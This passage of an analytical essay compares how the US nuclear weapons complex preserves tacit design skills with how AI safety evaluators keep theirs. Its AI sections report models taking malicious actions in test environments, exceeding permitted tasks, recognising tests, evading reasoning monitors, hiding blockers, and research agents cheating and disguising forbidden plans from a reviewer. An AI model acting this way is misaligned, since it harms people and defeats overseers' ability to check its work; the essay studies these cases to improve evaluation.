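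Mixing people from different places is probably the best thing about the programme. Abby Kerber, an engineer at the Kansas City plant, said in Sandia Lab News' *30th class completes Weapon Intern Program* (2025) that people who make parts seldom meet the military staff who use the finished weapons. Through the programme, she learned what mattered to them. Such mixing is a good remedy for Collins's mismatched salience, since a year of shared visits and projects gives people many chances to find out what they have failed to tell one another.

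The programme's manager, Nevan Shearer, told Sandia Lab News (2024) that participants gain insights that usually take a whole career to acquire, and that graduates often become leaders, but he gave no figures. Even if true, the claim about leaders is weak evidence that the programme works, because managers are likely to nominate people who were already doing well.

The programme is also small. It has produced just over 600 graduates, while the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts employment at NNSA's sites at about 60,000. Even if every graduate still worked there, they would make up about one worker in a hundred. Expanding the programme would take more staff away from their normal work for almost a year each, a drawback that Pantex's *Weapon Intern Program offers insight, opportunity* discusses.

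Los Alamos also runs a much shorter introduction for its own staff and others in the weapons complex, called Nuclear Fundamentals Orientation.

| | TITANS | Weapon Intern Program | Nuclear Fundamentals Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1996 | 1998 | 2019 |
| Students | Designers and computational physicists at Los Alamos | Staff from across the complex and the armed forces | Mostly weapons staff at Los Alamos |
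| Length | Three years, up to 20 hours a week | One year | Two online sessions and three half-days in person |
| Numbers | 10 to 15 students | 23 graduates in 2025, over 600 in all | 4,000 so far |
| Final assessment | Thesis and defence | Presentation, with feedback | None reported |

None of the three teaches the manual skills needed to machine plutonium or mix explosives. Production workers still learn those on the job, from colleagues who already have them.

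### Retired mentors and outside reviewers

Older experts do much of the teaching in the Sandia programme. Carla Busick, a retired senior scientist, mentors students, as does John Hogan, who taught the first class in 1998. More than 200 people teach in the programme, so it does not depend on one or two veterans.

People who have worked on a nuclear test are much harder to replace. Buffett reports that Livermore had fewer than 20 of them on its payroll in 2012, including retired staff it had kept on. A designer who was 30 when testing stopped turned 64 in 2026. The Chiles Commission wanted reviewers with test experience to check new designers' work, but within a few years hardly any such reviewers will be left.

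Buffett describes a thorough system of technical review between the laboratories, which leaves a written archive and earns scientists some recognition from their peers. She thought it preserved only explicit knowledge. This seems too harsh, because a designer who has to answer a rival's objections is practising the kind of judgement that MacKenzie and Spinardi found central to design work.

Review by a rival laboratory is most valuable if the rival would not make the same mistake. Los Alamos and Livermore have separate staff and a long history of competition. But both now rely on simulations, which they run on shared supercomputers, and neither can check its results with a nuclear test, so they could agree on a wrong answer. The laboratories do not publish the errors their reviews have found, so outsiders can't judge how well the reviews work.

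Livermore's scientists also help intelligence agencies assess foreign nuclear weapons. Buffett thought this was the laboratory's best way to pass on tacit knowledge, because it brings designers together to puzzle over an unfamiliar weapon. The work has a real customer and does not require a new American warhead. Its disadvantage as training is that analysts may not find out for years, if ever, whether they were right.

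### Designing weapons for practice

In 1998 engineers at Sandia planned a flight test of a guidance system for a nuclear bomb. Managers described the project as an exercise to maintain designers' skills. Critics accused the laboratory of trying to get around congressional limits on weapons design, and Sandia dropped the project. Both sides may have been right about what the engineers were doing. An exercise has to resemble real design work to be good practice, so it is hard for an outsider to tell the two apart.

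The Reliable Replacement Warhead raised the same problem on a larger scale. According to Buffett, Congress created the programme in 2004 to make existing weapons and their parts more reliable, longer-lasting and easier to certify. NNSA turned it into a plan for new warheads and listed keeping scientists interested and skilled as one of the benefits. Los Alamos and Livermore drew up competing designs.

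In 2008 the Energy and Defense departments appealed for money for a new warhead, arguing in part that the weapons programme was suffering a brain drain. NNSA's workforce had shrunk by a quarter since 1995, and half of the nuclear laboratories' scientists were over 50. Congress had already stopped funding the warhead, and it never went into production. Designers presumably got some practice from the design study, but workers at the plants got almost none.

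#### The Stockpile Responsiveness Program

Congress tried a different approach in November 2015. It ordered the Department of Energy to keep the whole range of weapons skills in use, without ordering a particular weapon. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Stockpile responsiveness program* (2015), gives the programme six objectives:

1. Continually exercise every capability needed to design, certify and manufacture a nuclear weapon.
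2. Pass on knowledge, skills and "direct experience" from one generation of designers and engineers to the next.
3. Demonstrate these abilities periodically, for example by building prototypes, flying them, and planning how to certify a weapon without a nuclear test.
4. Shorten the time needed to get from a design to a prototype and then to production.
5. Practise coordination between NNSA and the Department of Defense.
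6. Keep the ability to assess foreign nuclear weapons and build prototypes of them, and to test these without any nuclear yield.

This is the clearest official recognition that people keep weapons skills by using them. The objective on foreign weapons would give designers the sort of work Buffett favoured. The requirement to demonstrate abilities is also sensible, because a team that must deliver a prototype may discover that nobody remembers how to make one of the parts.

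For fiscal 2027 NNSA is combining four existing activities in a new programme for "rapid and advanced capabilities". It has asked for $499 million, compared with the $305 million that Congress gave the separate activities the year before (Liang 2026, *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*). Much of the programme's work, such as prototypes and faster design, matches the objectives of the 2015 law. But the programme is also meant to speed up the delivery of new weapons, so the $499 million does not measure what the government spends on keeping skills.

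#### The W93 and the return of real work

Gibson describes the W93 as the country's first new weapon in nearly 30 years. NNSA plans to begin full engineering development in fiscal 2027 and has asked for $1.1 billion for that year. Because the Navy is meant to deploy the warhead, the warhead's designers have to satisfy a customer and work with plants that must be able to make the parts. This work gives them far more thorough practice than a paper study would. Simone had some nuclear background from the Navy when he joined, but had never worked on designing a nuclear weapon.

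Experiments are another way to practise. At one Los Alamos facility, two accelerators take X-ray pictures of a mock weapon as it implodes, with another metal in place of the plutonium. A team there carried out an experiment in July 2025 after eight years of preparation, delayed by the pandemic, a loss of staff and faulty equipment. In September 2025 another team used a proton beam to film plutonium in motion, which nobody had done at its facility since 2007. One of the scientists had worked on the project since 2016. Los Alamos National Laboratory does not say how much of those nine years was spent relearning the technique and how much went to approvals and equipment.

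These experiments are more like the old nuclear tests than any course is, because a team has to predict a result, build something and find out whether the prediction was right. But they cover only part of a weapon's behaviour, and a scientist who has to wait eight years for a result will see few in a career.

The X-ray facility has also started hiring physics graduates before they go to graduate school. David Moir, a physicist who came to Los Alamos 54 years ago, proposed this because he feared that universities would produce too few physicists. The laboratory hired seven graduates in the first two years. They begin by working beside the people who operate the accelerators, and they get to fire an experiment. One has since left for graduate school, and the laboratory hopes that graduate will return.

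In 2008 the Defense Science Board complained that the weapons complex had too little real work to keep people in practice. NNSA's 2027 budget supports seven warhead programmes at once, and the main difficulty now is finding enough experienced people to do the work and train everyone else at the same time.

### Can practice become an excuse for weapons?

Some critics do not accept that the country needs to keep every design and testing skill. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* cites as an example a 1998 report from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that also works on nuclear weapons. In their view, if the aim is to look after existing warheads, that work is the relevant practice, and designers do not need new warheads.

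The critics also point out that the people who say they need practice would benefit from it. A laboratory that wants a new warhead can always argue that its designers are losing their skills. Outsiders can't easily check such a claim, because the evidence is classified and the best-qualified judges work for the laboratories.

Scheber and Harvey reply to this in a report on the country's readiness to design and produce new warheads. They argue that such readiness reduces long-term risk for the United States and its allies, but they do not call for any particular weapon. On this view, the ability to design warheads is a kind of insurance. If a fault appeared in an old warhead, or an enemy developed a defence against it, the government would need people who could design a replacement, and training them would take at least five years.

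Scheber and Harvey are right that a country can keep its designers in practice without deploying anything new. The 2015 law offers one way, through prototypes and studies of foreign weapons. But critics have reason to worry that such work will lead to new weapons. Liang reports that NNSA hints at three new weapons in its 2027 request, within a "futures" budget of $100 million, and the agency has put prototyping in the same programme as efforts to deliver new weapons faster. NNSA justifies these plans by military need, not by a shortage of practice. Still, combining the two makes it harder for Congress to fund practice without also helping to start a new weapon.

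The case for developing a new warhead to give designers practice was strongest around 2008, when they had little new to do. With seven programmes under way, the need for practice is a poor reason to start another. A new warhead could even worsen the shortage of teachers by taking experienced designers away from their trainees.

### A workforce of newcomers

The Chiles Commission worried that the weapons complex had too few young people. Brian Albright, a physicist and Laboratory Fellow at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told the laboratory that more than half of its staff have now been there for less than five years, which makes it harder to mentor people and pass on knowledge.

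The change has been fast. Los Alamos National Laboratory had about 13,400 employees in 2021 and was hiring about 1,000 a year. At that rate, five years of recruits would have made up less than 40 per cent of the staff, even if none had left. Hiring must have sped up considerably since then.

Most people at Los Alamos have worked there for less than five years, but this does not show that most of its designers are too new to be productive, even if a designer needs at least that long. The figure covers everyone from plutonium workers to office staff, and most of them do not need a designer's training. It also counts time at Los Alamos rather than total experience, so an engineer who has moved from another weapons site counts as a newcomer. A separate figure for designers or pit makers would be much more informative, but the laboratory has not given one.

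Albright also said that scientists at the laboratory are publishing fewer journal articles, although its technical workforce is larger than ever. He and other Fellows are trying to find out why. Experienced scientists may be too busy teaching, or more of the staff may now do production and classified work that they would not publish.

Recruiting was already difficult before this expansion. In 2012 GAO found that the sites were short of qualified candidates, partly because staff in secure areas could not use their mobile phones or social media, which put off younger people. Pay was also a problem, at least at Livermore, where Buffett heard that young scientists could earn several times as much in private companies. The laboratory also tended to promote its best scientists into management, where they had less time to teach. It had begun to reward excellent science with higher pay, but it was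 too early to know if this would help.

NNSA's federal staff, who supervise the contractors, faced two disruptions in 2025. In February the Department of Energy dismissed some of them as part of government-wide cuts. Press reports put the number at more than 300, while the department said it was under 50. NNSA withdrew most of the dismissals within days. In October, during a government shutdown, it furloughed about 1,400 federal employees and kept fewer than 400 at work.

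Neither episode removed the designers and machinists, who work for the contractors, and people are unlikely to forget a skill in a few weeks. The greater danger is that experienced officials will decide to leave, because the weapons complex needs their skills too. For example, an official experienced in disputes over safety rules might have settled the one at the FOGBANK plant sooner.

### Searching old records with AI

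Los Alamos has recently built something like the searchable network that the Bulletin warned about in 1999. Its Terrier system lets people with the right clearance search more than two million classified documents by asking questions in ordinary language. The documents include records from Rocky Flats as well as the laboratory's own.

The developers first interviewed weapons experts and mapped the field's main concepts and the connections between them. They then had to link each document to the map. They estimated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue everything, so they used software. One program converts old typescript and handwriting into digital text. Large language models then summarise each document and pick out keywords, which experts can check.

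A user types a question, Terrier finds documents that address it, and the user can ask follow-up questions. Terrier's developers chose to have it return results from the records rather than a general answer written by the model. This is sensible, because a designer can look at the original record and decide whether to believe it. The system also has to check that each user is allowed to see a document, which was one of the hardest parts to get right.

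Terrier could be a real help to a team like Y-12's in 2007, because a good search tool might have immediately found the original makers' notes on similar failures. But no search tool could have found a note about the impurity, because nobody had written one. Readers also can't use Terrier to learn which details of an old test record to distrust unless somebody recorded the reasons.

There is less public evidence about AI in design work. OpenAI's models began running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, around early 2025. The laboratory is rewriting its weapons codes for Venado's newer type of processor. Jimmy Fung, who directs some of that work, says the rewrite will let scientists explore uses of AI with the codes. A 2025 law gave NNSA $115 million to speed up its AI work. Los Alamos has not described a warhead part that AI helped to design, or compared designers who use the models with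 designers who don't.

Such tools could help a new designer learn faster by finding in minutes what used to take weeks to find. They could also do the rough calculations and first drafts that new designers have traditionally learned from. Guzik's warning about trusting a simulation applies equally to a language model, and a designer needs practice to know when an answer looks wrong.

The laboratories publish some figures for the time their new tools save. A high-speed scanner saved 36 hours of work on six boxes of records. Gibson reports that an online information package saves each new member of the W93 team an estimated 55 hours of searching. These savings are worthwhile, but 55 hours is less than a week and a half of work in an apprenticeship of at least five years.

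Neither figure measures skill, nor do the other published numbers, which count films, documents and graduates. Measuring skill would be difficult but possible. For instance, Los Alamos could ask TITANS graduates, other recent recruits and veterans to predict the result of each big experiment separately, and compare their accuracy over the years. It has not published such a comparison.

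## What AI safety evaluators learn by practice

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, used to judge its risks. The work is only a few years old. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, has done it since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No organisation is known to have stopped evaluating AI for years and then tried to start again, so there is no known AI equivalent of FOGBANK. The evidence about evaluators' skill comes instead from tests in which a small detail changed the result, and from attempts to hand parts of the work to AI.

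### One evaluation from start to finish

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI gave a biosecurity organisation called SecureBio early access to its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers got access on 26 October and sent their first findings four days later. They received updated versions of the model on 6 November and delivered their final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days after that.

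Evaluators begin by choosing a risk to test for. SecureBio wanted to know whether the model could help someone misuse biology and whether its safeguards would stop that. Companies usually list the risks they test for in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It also has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model does not report that something prevented it from doing its work.

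A newcomer can take over such a list in an afternoon, but somebody has to notice or imagine the next entry. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that some failures have no tests because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to measure.

Evaluators then write tasks that would reveal the risk. SecureBio used several sets of biology questions and a set of requests for help with evading screening. The wording of a task can decide the result. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, describes a UK AISI test of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated computer systems. The model took malicious actions, such as attacking suppliers of open-source software, up to 12 per cent of the time when it was unclear whether the exercise allowed internet access. Evaluators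 might disagree about whether that ambiguity was a flaw in the task or its most useful part, since real users often give unclear instructions.

Evaluators also have to check that existing tasks measure what they are supposed to. Before Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), they read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers. Anyone can follow this published procedure, but how much a reader notices probably depends on how many bad benchmarks they have seen.

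The third step is elicitation, which means drawing out an AI system's full ability through prompts, tools and set-up. Some of this depends on access. SecureBio tested one version of the model without any biological safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. OpenAI never released that version, and outsiders could not have made it.

In its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR, a non-profit group that tests AI agents, advises evaluators to separate an agent's real failures from spurious ones, such as those caused by a faulty tool, but evaluators must still recognise which kind has occurred. Results also depend on how much computing an agent may use on a task, which most tests cap. UK AISI found that raising the cap changed both how capable agents appeared and how fast they seemed to be improving.

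Running the test is the most explicit part of an evaluator's job, because software does most of it and evaluators share much of that software. Chen and colleagues, for example, ran some of their tests with Petri, an open-source tool that has one AI model play out a scenario to test whether another misbehaves. Petri ran on Inspect, free testing software from UK AISI.

After the run, evaluators read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, because a score shows how often a model failed but not why. Reading them is slow and easy to get wrong. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact in which AI agents did research on their own. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, described in dense jargon. The researchers who looked through these logs often formed biased or mistaken impressions. This is good evidence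 that reading transcripts is hard, though it does not show that people get better at it with practice.

A fixed rule, another AI model, or a person can do the grading. Petri's scale for one kind of misbehaviour runs from 1, for a clear refusal, to 10. An answer that gives "meaningful partial assistance" with something harmful scores 5 to 7. The scale is public, but in biology or chemistry only a specialist can judge whether partial help is meaningful.

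Even a company testing its own model can be unsure of its figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the reported hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, fell from 4.2 to 2 per cent within about three hours. Four other measures also changed. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. The figure for the previous model also dropped, from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent, so OpenAI had probably changed how it measured or counted rather than the model.

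Finally, testers have to decide what a result means. SecureBio found no clear jump in biological ability. Its most important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused the screening-evasion requests when OpenAI had switched off the separate programs that check conversations. Versions with all the normal safeguards refused every time. SecureBio reported the early version's behavior as a problem because earlier models had refused even without those programs, though a tester could reasonably have called the result a pass, since the public would get only the protected version. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request.

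The testers could see that something had changed because they had tested the earlier models. But a newcomer could have learned this from SecureBio's published report on GPT-6 Astra, so good records would have been enough in this case. Deciding how far to trust the repair takes more judgement. A perfect score on the test that exposed a fault is weaker evidence than a good score on a fresh test of the same kind, because a developer can fix the model's responses to particular requests without fixing the underlying tendency.

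### How two settings tripled a score

The best-documented example of a set-up changing a result comes from a test of reasoning, not safety. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and goal by trying things. Humans can solve all the games, but the leading models at the time, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored below 1 per cent. The foundation studied 160 of the models' attempts and found three systematic reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

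A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 per cent that summer. This puzzled OpenAI's staff, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how they read its attempts to find out why. At first they too thought the model was not very bright, since it spent a long time on each move and made little progress. Then they found two causes in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test:

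1. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.
2. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part, and the model lost track of its early moves as well.

OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

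OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but the foundation later found a similar gap itself. It now publishes two results for each such model, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The standard set-up is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up uses the memory features its maker designed for it. The latest scores in the table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

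| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games only) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The set-up also changes how much other choices matter, such as how much reasoning to allow. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning setting tested with the adapted set-up, but between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the standard one. An evaluator who used the standard set-up at the "low" setting would have reported 17.5 per cent for a model that could score 98 per cent at the same setting with better memory.

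Both scores are correct, but the standard set-up is better for comparing models on equal terms. When evaluators test for a dangerous ability, they usually need to know what a determined user could get out of a model, and the adapted set-up comes much closer to measuring that. If ARC-AGI-3 had tested a dangerous ability, the standard score would have given false reassurance.

Evaluators can also go too far the other way and build a harness that does part of the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, proposed a rule that allows general settings open to all of a company's customers, but not a harness that is made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of it.

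The episode resembles that of the capacitor lead in the TEA laser. Anyone can now write down the two settings in a sentence and copy them, but finding them was harder. OpenAI's staff looked beyond the obvious explanation because they knew how the model worked in their own products and expected it to do better. They had also already seen another public benchmark give surprisingly low scores for the same reason. Chollet said that ARC Prize and OpenAI had many exchanges about how to test the models. Documentation alone was evidently not enough for a capable outside team.

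### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Unlike an aging pit, an AI model can behave differently when something suggests that it is being tested, and some models now mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", its term for a model reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. According to the system card reviewed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

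If a model writes that a scenario looks artificial and then refuses a harmful request, it might have refused anyway, or it might have refused only because of that. The evaluator could compare runs with and without such remarks, but the scenarios that provoke them are probably the least realistic ones, so the two groups differ in other ways too.

A model's silence is also hard to interpret, because a model does not write down everything that affects its behaviour. In the UK AISI test of GPT-6 Astra, the model often went beyond its permitted task without a user's permission, after receiving only automated messages. In 27 per cent of cases, it stated that the messages were automated. The transcripts do not show how often it had registered this without mentioning it.

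An evaluator can respond by making tests more realistic. This takes knowledge of how people use the model, and it makes new results harder to compare with old ones. Developers can also try to avoid training that increases signs of test awareness. Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that did so in their work on larger models. This is sensible, but it catches only detectable awareness, and a model that mentions tests less often may still recognise them just as well.

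Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should also consider the findings on test awareness. This reading of the evidence is correct, but it puts more weight on the reader's judgement. Before 1992, a designer could settle an argument about a warhead by exploding one, but a safety evaluator has no comparable test for how a model will behave once it is certain that nobody is checking.

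### Whether AI can carry the skill

If AI systems could do the evaluators' work, it would matter much less whether people kept the skill. Among several relevant studies from 2026, AI did best in the one where people had already decided what to measure.

Chen and colleagues had AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents produced 1,601 methods in total. The best method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

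Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared AI methods with ideas from 28 researchers, who each had at least a year's experience of AI safety and up to eight hours to propose methods. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the AI method closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, while the best human idea closed 20 per cent.

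The contest was uneven because the agents could learn from each result, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The AI figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher, and making many attempts cheaply is a real advantage.

People still did most of the evaluators' work in this study. They chose the failures, checked the benchmarks by hand, hid some of the tests and built a monitor to catch cheating. They needed the monitor because 39 of the methods involved cheating. In most of these cases the agent reran the same method to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. A person had to foresee such tricks to guard against them.

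In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a kind of judgement that cannot be scored automatically. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60 per cent of the time, and the other models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

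The models near chance included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the benchmark cannot rank the models reliably, but the results suggest that this kind of judgement does not automatically improve with a model's other abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, topped a rival benchmark of research taste, TasteVal, though he adds that it may have serious problems. Researchers do not yet seem to agree on how to measure taste.

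Some of the models' mistakes were simple. For example, reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues also showed the models examples of the researchers' past preferences, as a rough substitute for an apprenticeship. This helped some models but not others, and many picked up crude rules about things like which techniques a particular researcher liked.

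Baig and colleagues found that before any discussion, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53 per cent of the time. After discussion, overall agreement was 49 per cent, though it was 68 per cent for judgements that the researchers still felt strongly about. Experienced evaluators may therefore share less tacit judgement than they think, at least about proposals like these. Haste may partly explain the disagreement. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

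The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as planning a research project and designing graphics, and held them to the standard it expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two of six models scored 65 per cent on average across 11 tasks. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a grader.

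These tasks resemble an evaluator's work more than puzzle games do, since evaluators also have to plan studies and pick out what matters. But Epoch is one organisation with its own standards, and the models improved quickly, with the top score rising 17 points between October and November.

AI could also help by teaching beginners, and a biology trial gives some idea of how well that works for manual skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue that safety research should measure this kind of effect. They call it uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the AI than without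 it.

The result fits Polanyi's view that instructions leave a gap that learners must close by practice. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and its models, from mid-2025, were well out of date by late 2026. The trial is also weak evidence about training evaluators, because they work at a keyboard and can show an AI system almost everything they are doing. It still gives evaluators reason to be careful with written tests, since a model can answer questions about laboratory work well without making a beginner noticeably more successful at it.

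*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing safety research to AI could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work. The AI's mistakes can go unnoticed where an answer is hard to check, and to catch them people would need the same judgement they had hoped to stop practising.

### The case that evaluation is mostly explicit

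Much of what made FOGBANK hard to recover does not apply to AI evaluation. A test is mostly software, which can be copied exactly, whereas Y-12 could not copy its old purification process even with some of the records. If the organisation has also saved the model, the settings and the transcripts, a later team can rerun the test on the same model, without first building a plant, and check whether it gets the same answer.

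Practice is also cheap and quick. SecureBio finished its assessment in under three weeks, while a nuclear test could take years to prepare. A beginner can change one setting, rerun a small test and see the result the same day. This should make it much easier to replace a lost skill by trial and error.

Evaluators also have far more chances to learn from one another than warhead makers do. OpenAI published its discovery about ARC-AGI-3 at the end of July 2026. ARC Prize had added the adapted set-up to its public code and testing policy by the time it reported its results for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. A detail that only insiders had known became common knowledge within months. Collins described the same process in physics, where contact between laboratories made hidden know-how routine.

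This argument is strong for the parts of the work that evaluators publish, but they often leave out a good deal. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch had recently reviewed eight AI benchmarks, of which it verified one, found three flawed and could not judge the other four because there was too little information. These benchmarks may not be typical, but they show that some public tests are flawed or poorly documented. Tests for dangerous abilities are probably harder to rerun, because evaluators have good reason to keep the questions secret and only the developer can supply a model without its safeguards.

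Saved tests also go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 went from almost impossible to completely solved in eight months, and its makers plan to launch a replacement in early 2027. Chen and colleagues note that people have to keep adjusting benchmarks as models improve. Stored tests would still be useful after a pause in evaluation if AI progress had paused too, but if models had kept improving, the tests would be too easy. Evaluators would then have to rely on their ability to design new ones, which is probably the least explicit part of their work.

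Evaluators who depend on grants or contracts benefit if others believe their work takes rare expertise, just as weapons designers did. AI companies benefit when a low score turns out to be the tester's fault. A simpler explanation for many of the field's difficulties is that it is young. In 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy judged that capability evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play. Some of what evaluators now learn by experience may be knowledge that nobody has had time to write down yet.

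The best way to find out would be an experiment modelled on what Collins observed with the TEA laser. A team that had never run a particular evaluation would receive the code, the instructions and the same model, but have no contact with the evaluation's designers. It would try to reproduce the original score and explain the failures. A second team would do the same with the designers' help. No one seems to have published such a study or measured how long a new evaluator needs to become competent or how quickly an experienced one gets out of practice. The experiment would be cheap by the standards of the weapons complex, and evaluators could run it now, while the designers of today's tests are still available.

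## Keeping evaluation skills alive through a lull

AI evaluators are unlikely to lose their skills unless there is a lull, a period of years in which they seldom use a skill because work, money or urgency has declined. No lull is under way in December 2026. AI is improving quickly, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes strong interest from job candidates and generous support from donors.

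Interruptions so far have lasted no more than a couple of months, which is too short for anyone to forget a skill. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced in August that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold while staff did smaller training runs and evaluations, so a pause in training can give evaluators more to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, that also stopped evaluation of the most capable models. UK AISI stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents under test acted against real people, an incident it reported in August. It was ready to resume most of the work by 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

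### How the work could dry up

AI progress could stall. The forum post *What happens if we have another AI winter* cites an estimate that by 2030 companies could train models with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. Going much further would take over 40 per cent of US electricity. The main risk the post describes is that safety researchers who had predicted powerful AI by 2030 would lose credibility and influence. Evaluators would still have existing models to test, but fewer people might want to pay for the testing.

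Funding could also disappear while AI kept improving. Benjamin Todd warned in *AI stocks could crash* that some donors to AI safety hold shares in AI companies and might lose half their capital in a crash. METR depends on donations, and AI companies give it free access to their models. At present the field is more likely to have too much money than too little. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets, only part of which would go to AI safety, and asks how much the field could use well. But if much of this wealth comes from AI companies, a crash would hurt the field more than it would have before.

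A third possibility is a long, deliberate pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a global halt to advanced AI development that might last decades, until researchers were justifiably confident that it was safe to resume. Evaluators would have to help decide when it was safe, after years without a new frontier model to practise on.

A lull can affect a single group. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, but it has no legal power to demand it.

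Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends using slow periods to draft regulations, so that they are ready when an AI incident alarms politicians. Evaluation skills can't be set aside for years like a draft law, because people lose them without practice.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody knows whether there is a short or a long time to prepare for transformative AI. His median date for its arrival is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away, though he told Wiblin in July 2026 that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. A project that takes five years to produce results therefore keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. Ord's examples include training students and building new research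 fields.

None of these writers uses the history of the weapons complex, and nobody else seems to have applied it to evaluators' skills. The nearest attempt, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), draws lessons from the early nuclear era about creating defence institutions rather than preserving skills. The measures below are therefore inferences from the nuclear record, and their costs are rough estimates.

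### Six measures and what they might cost

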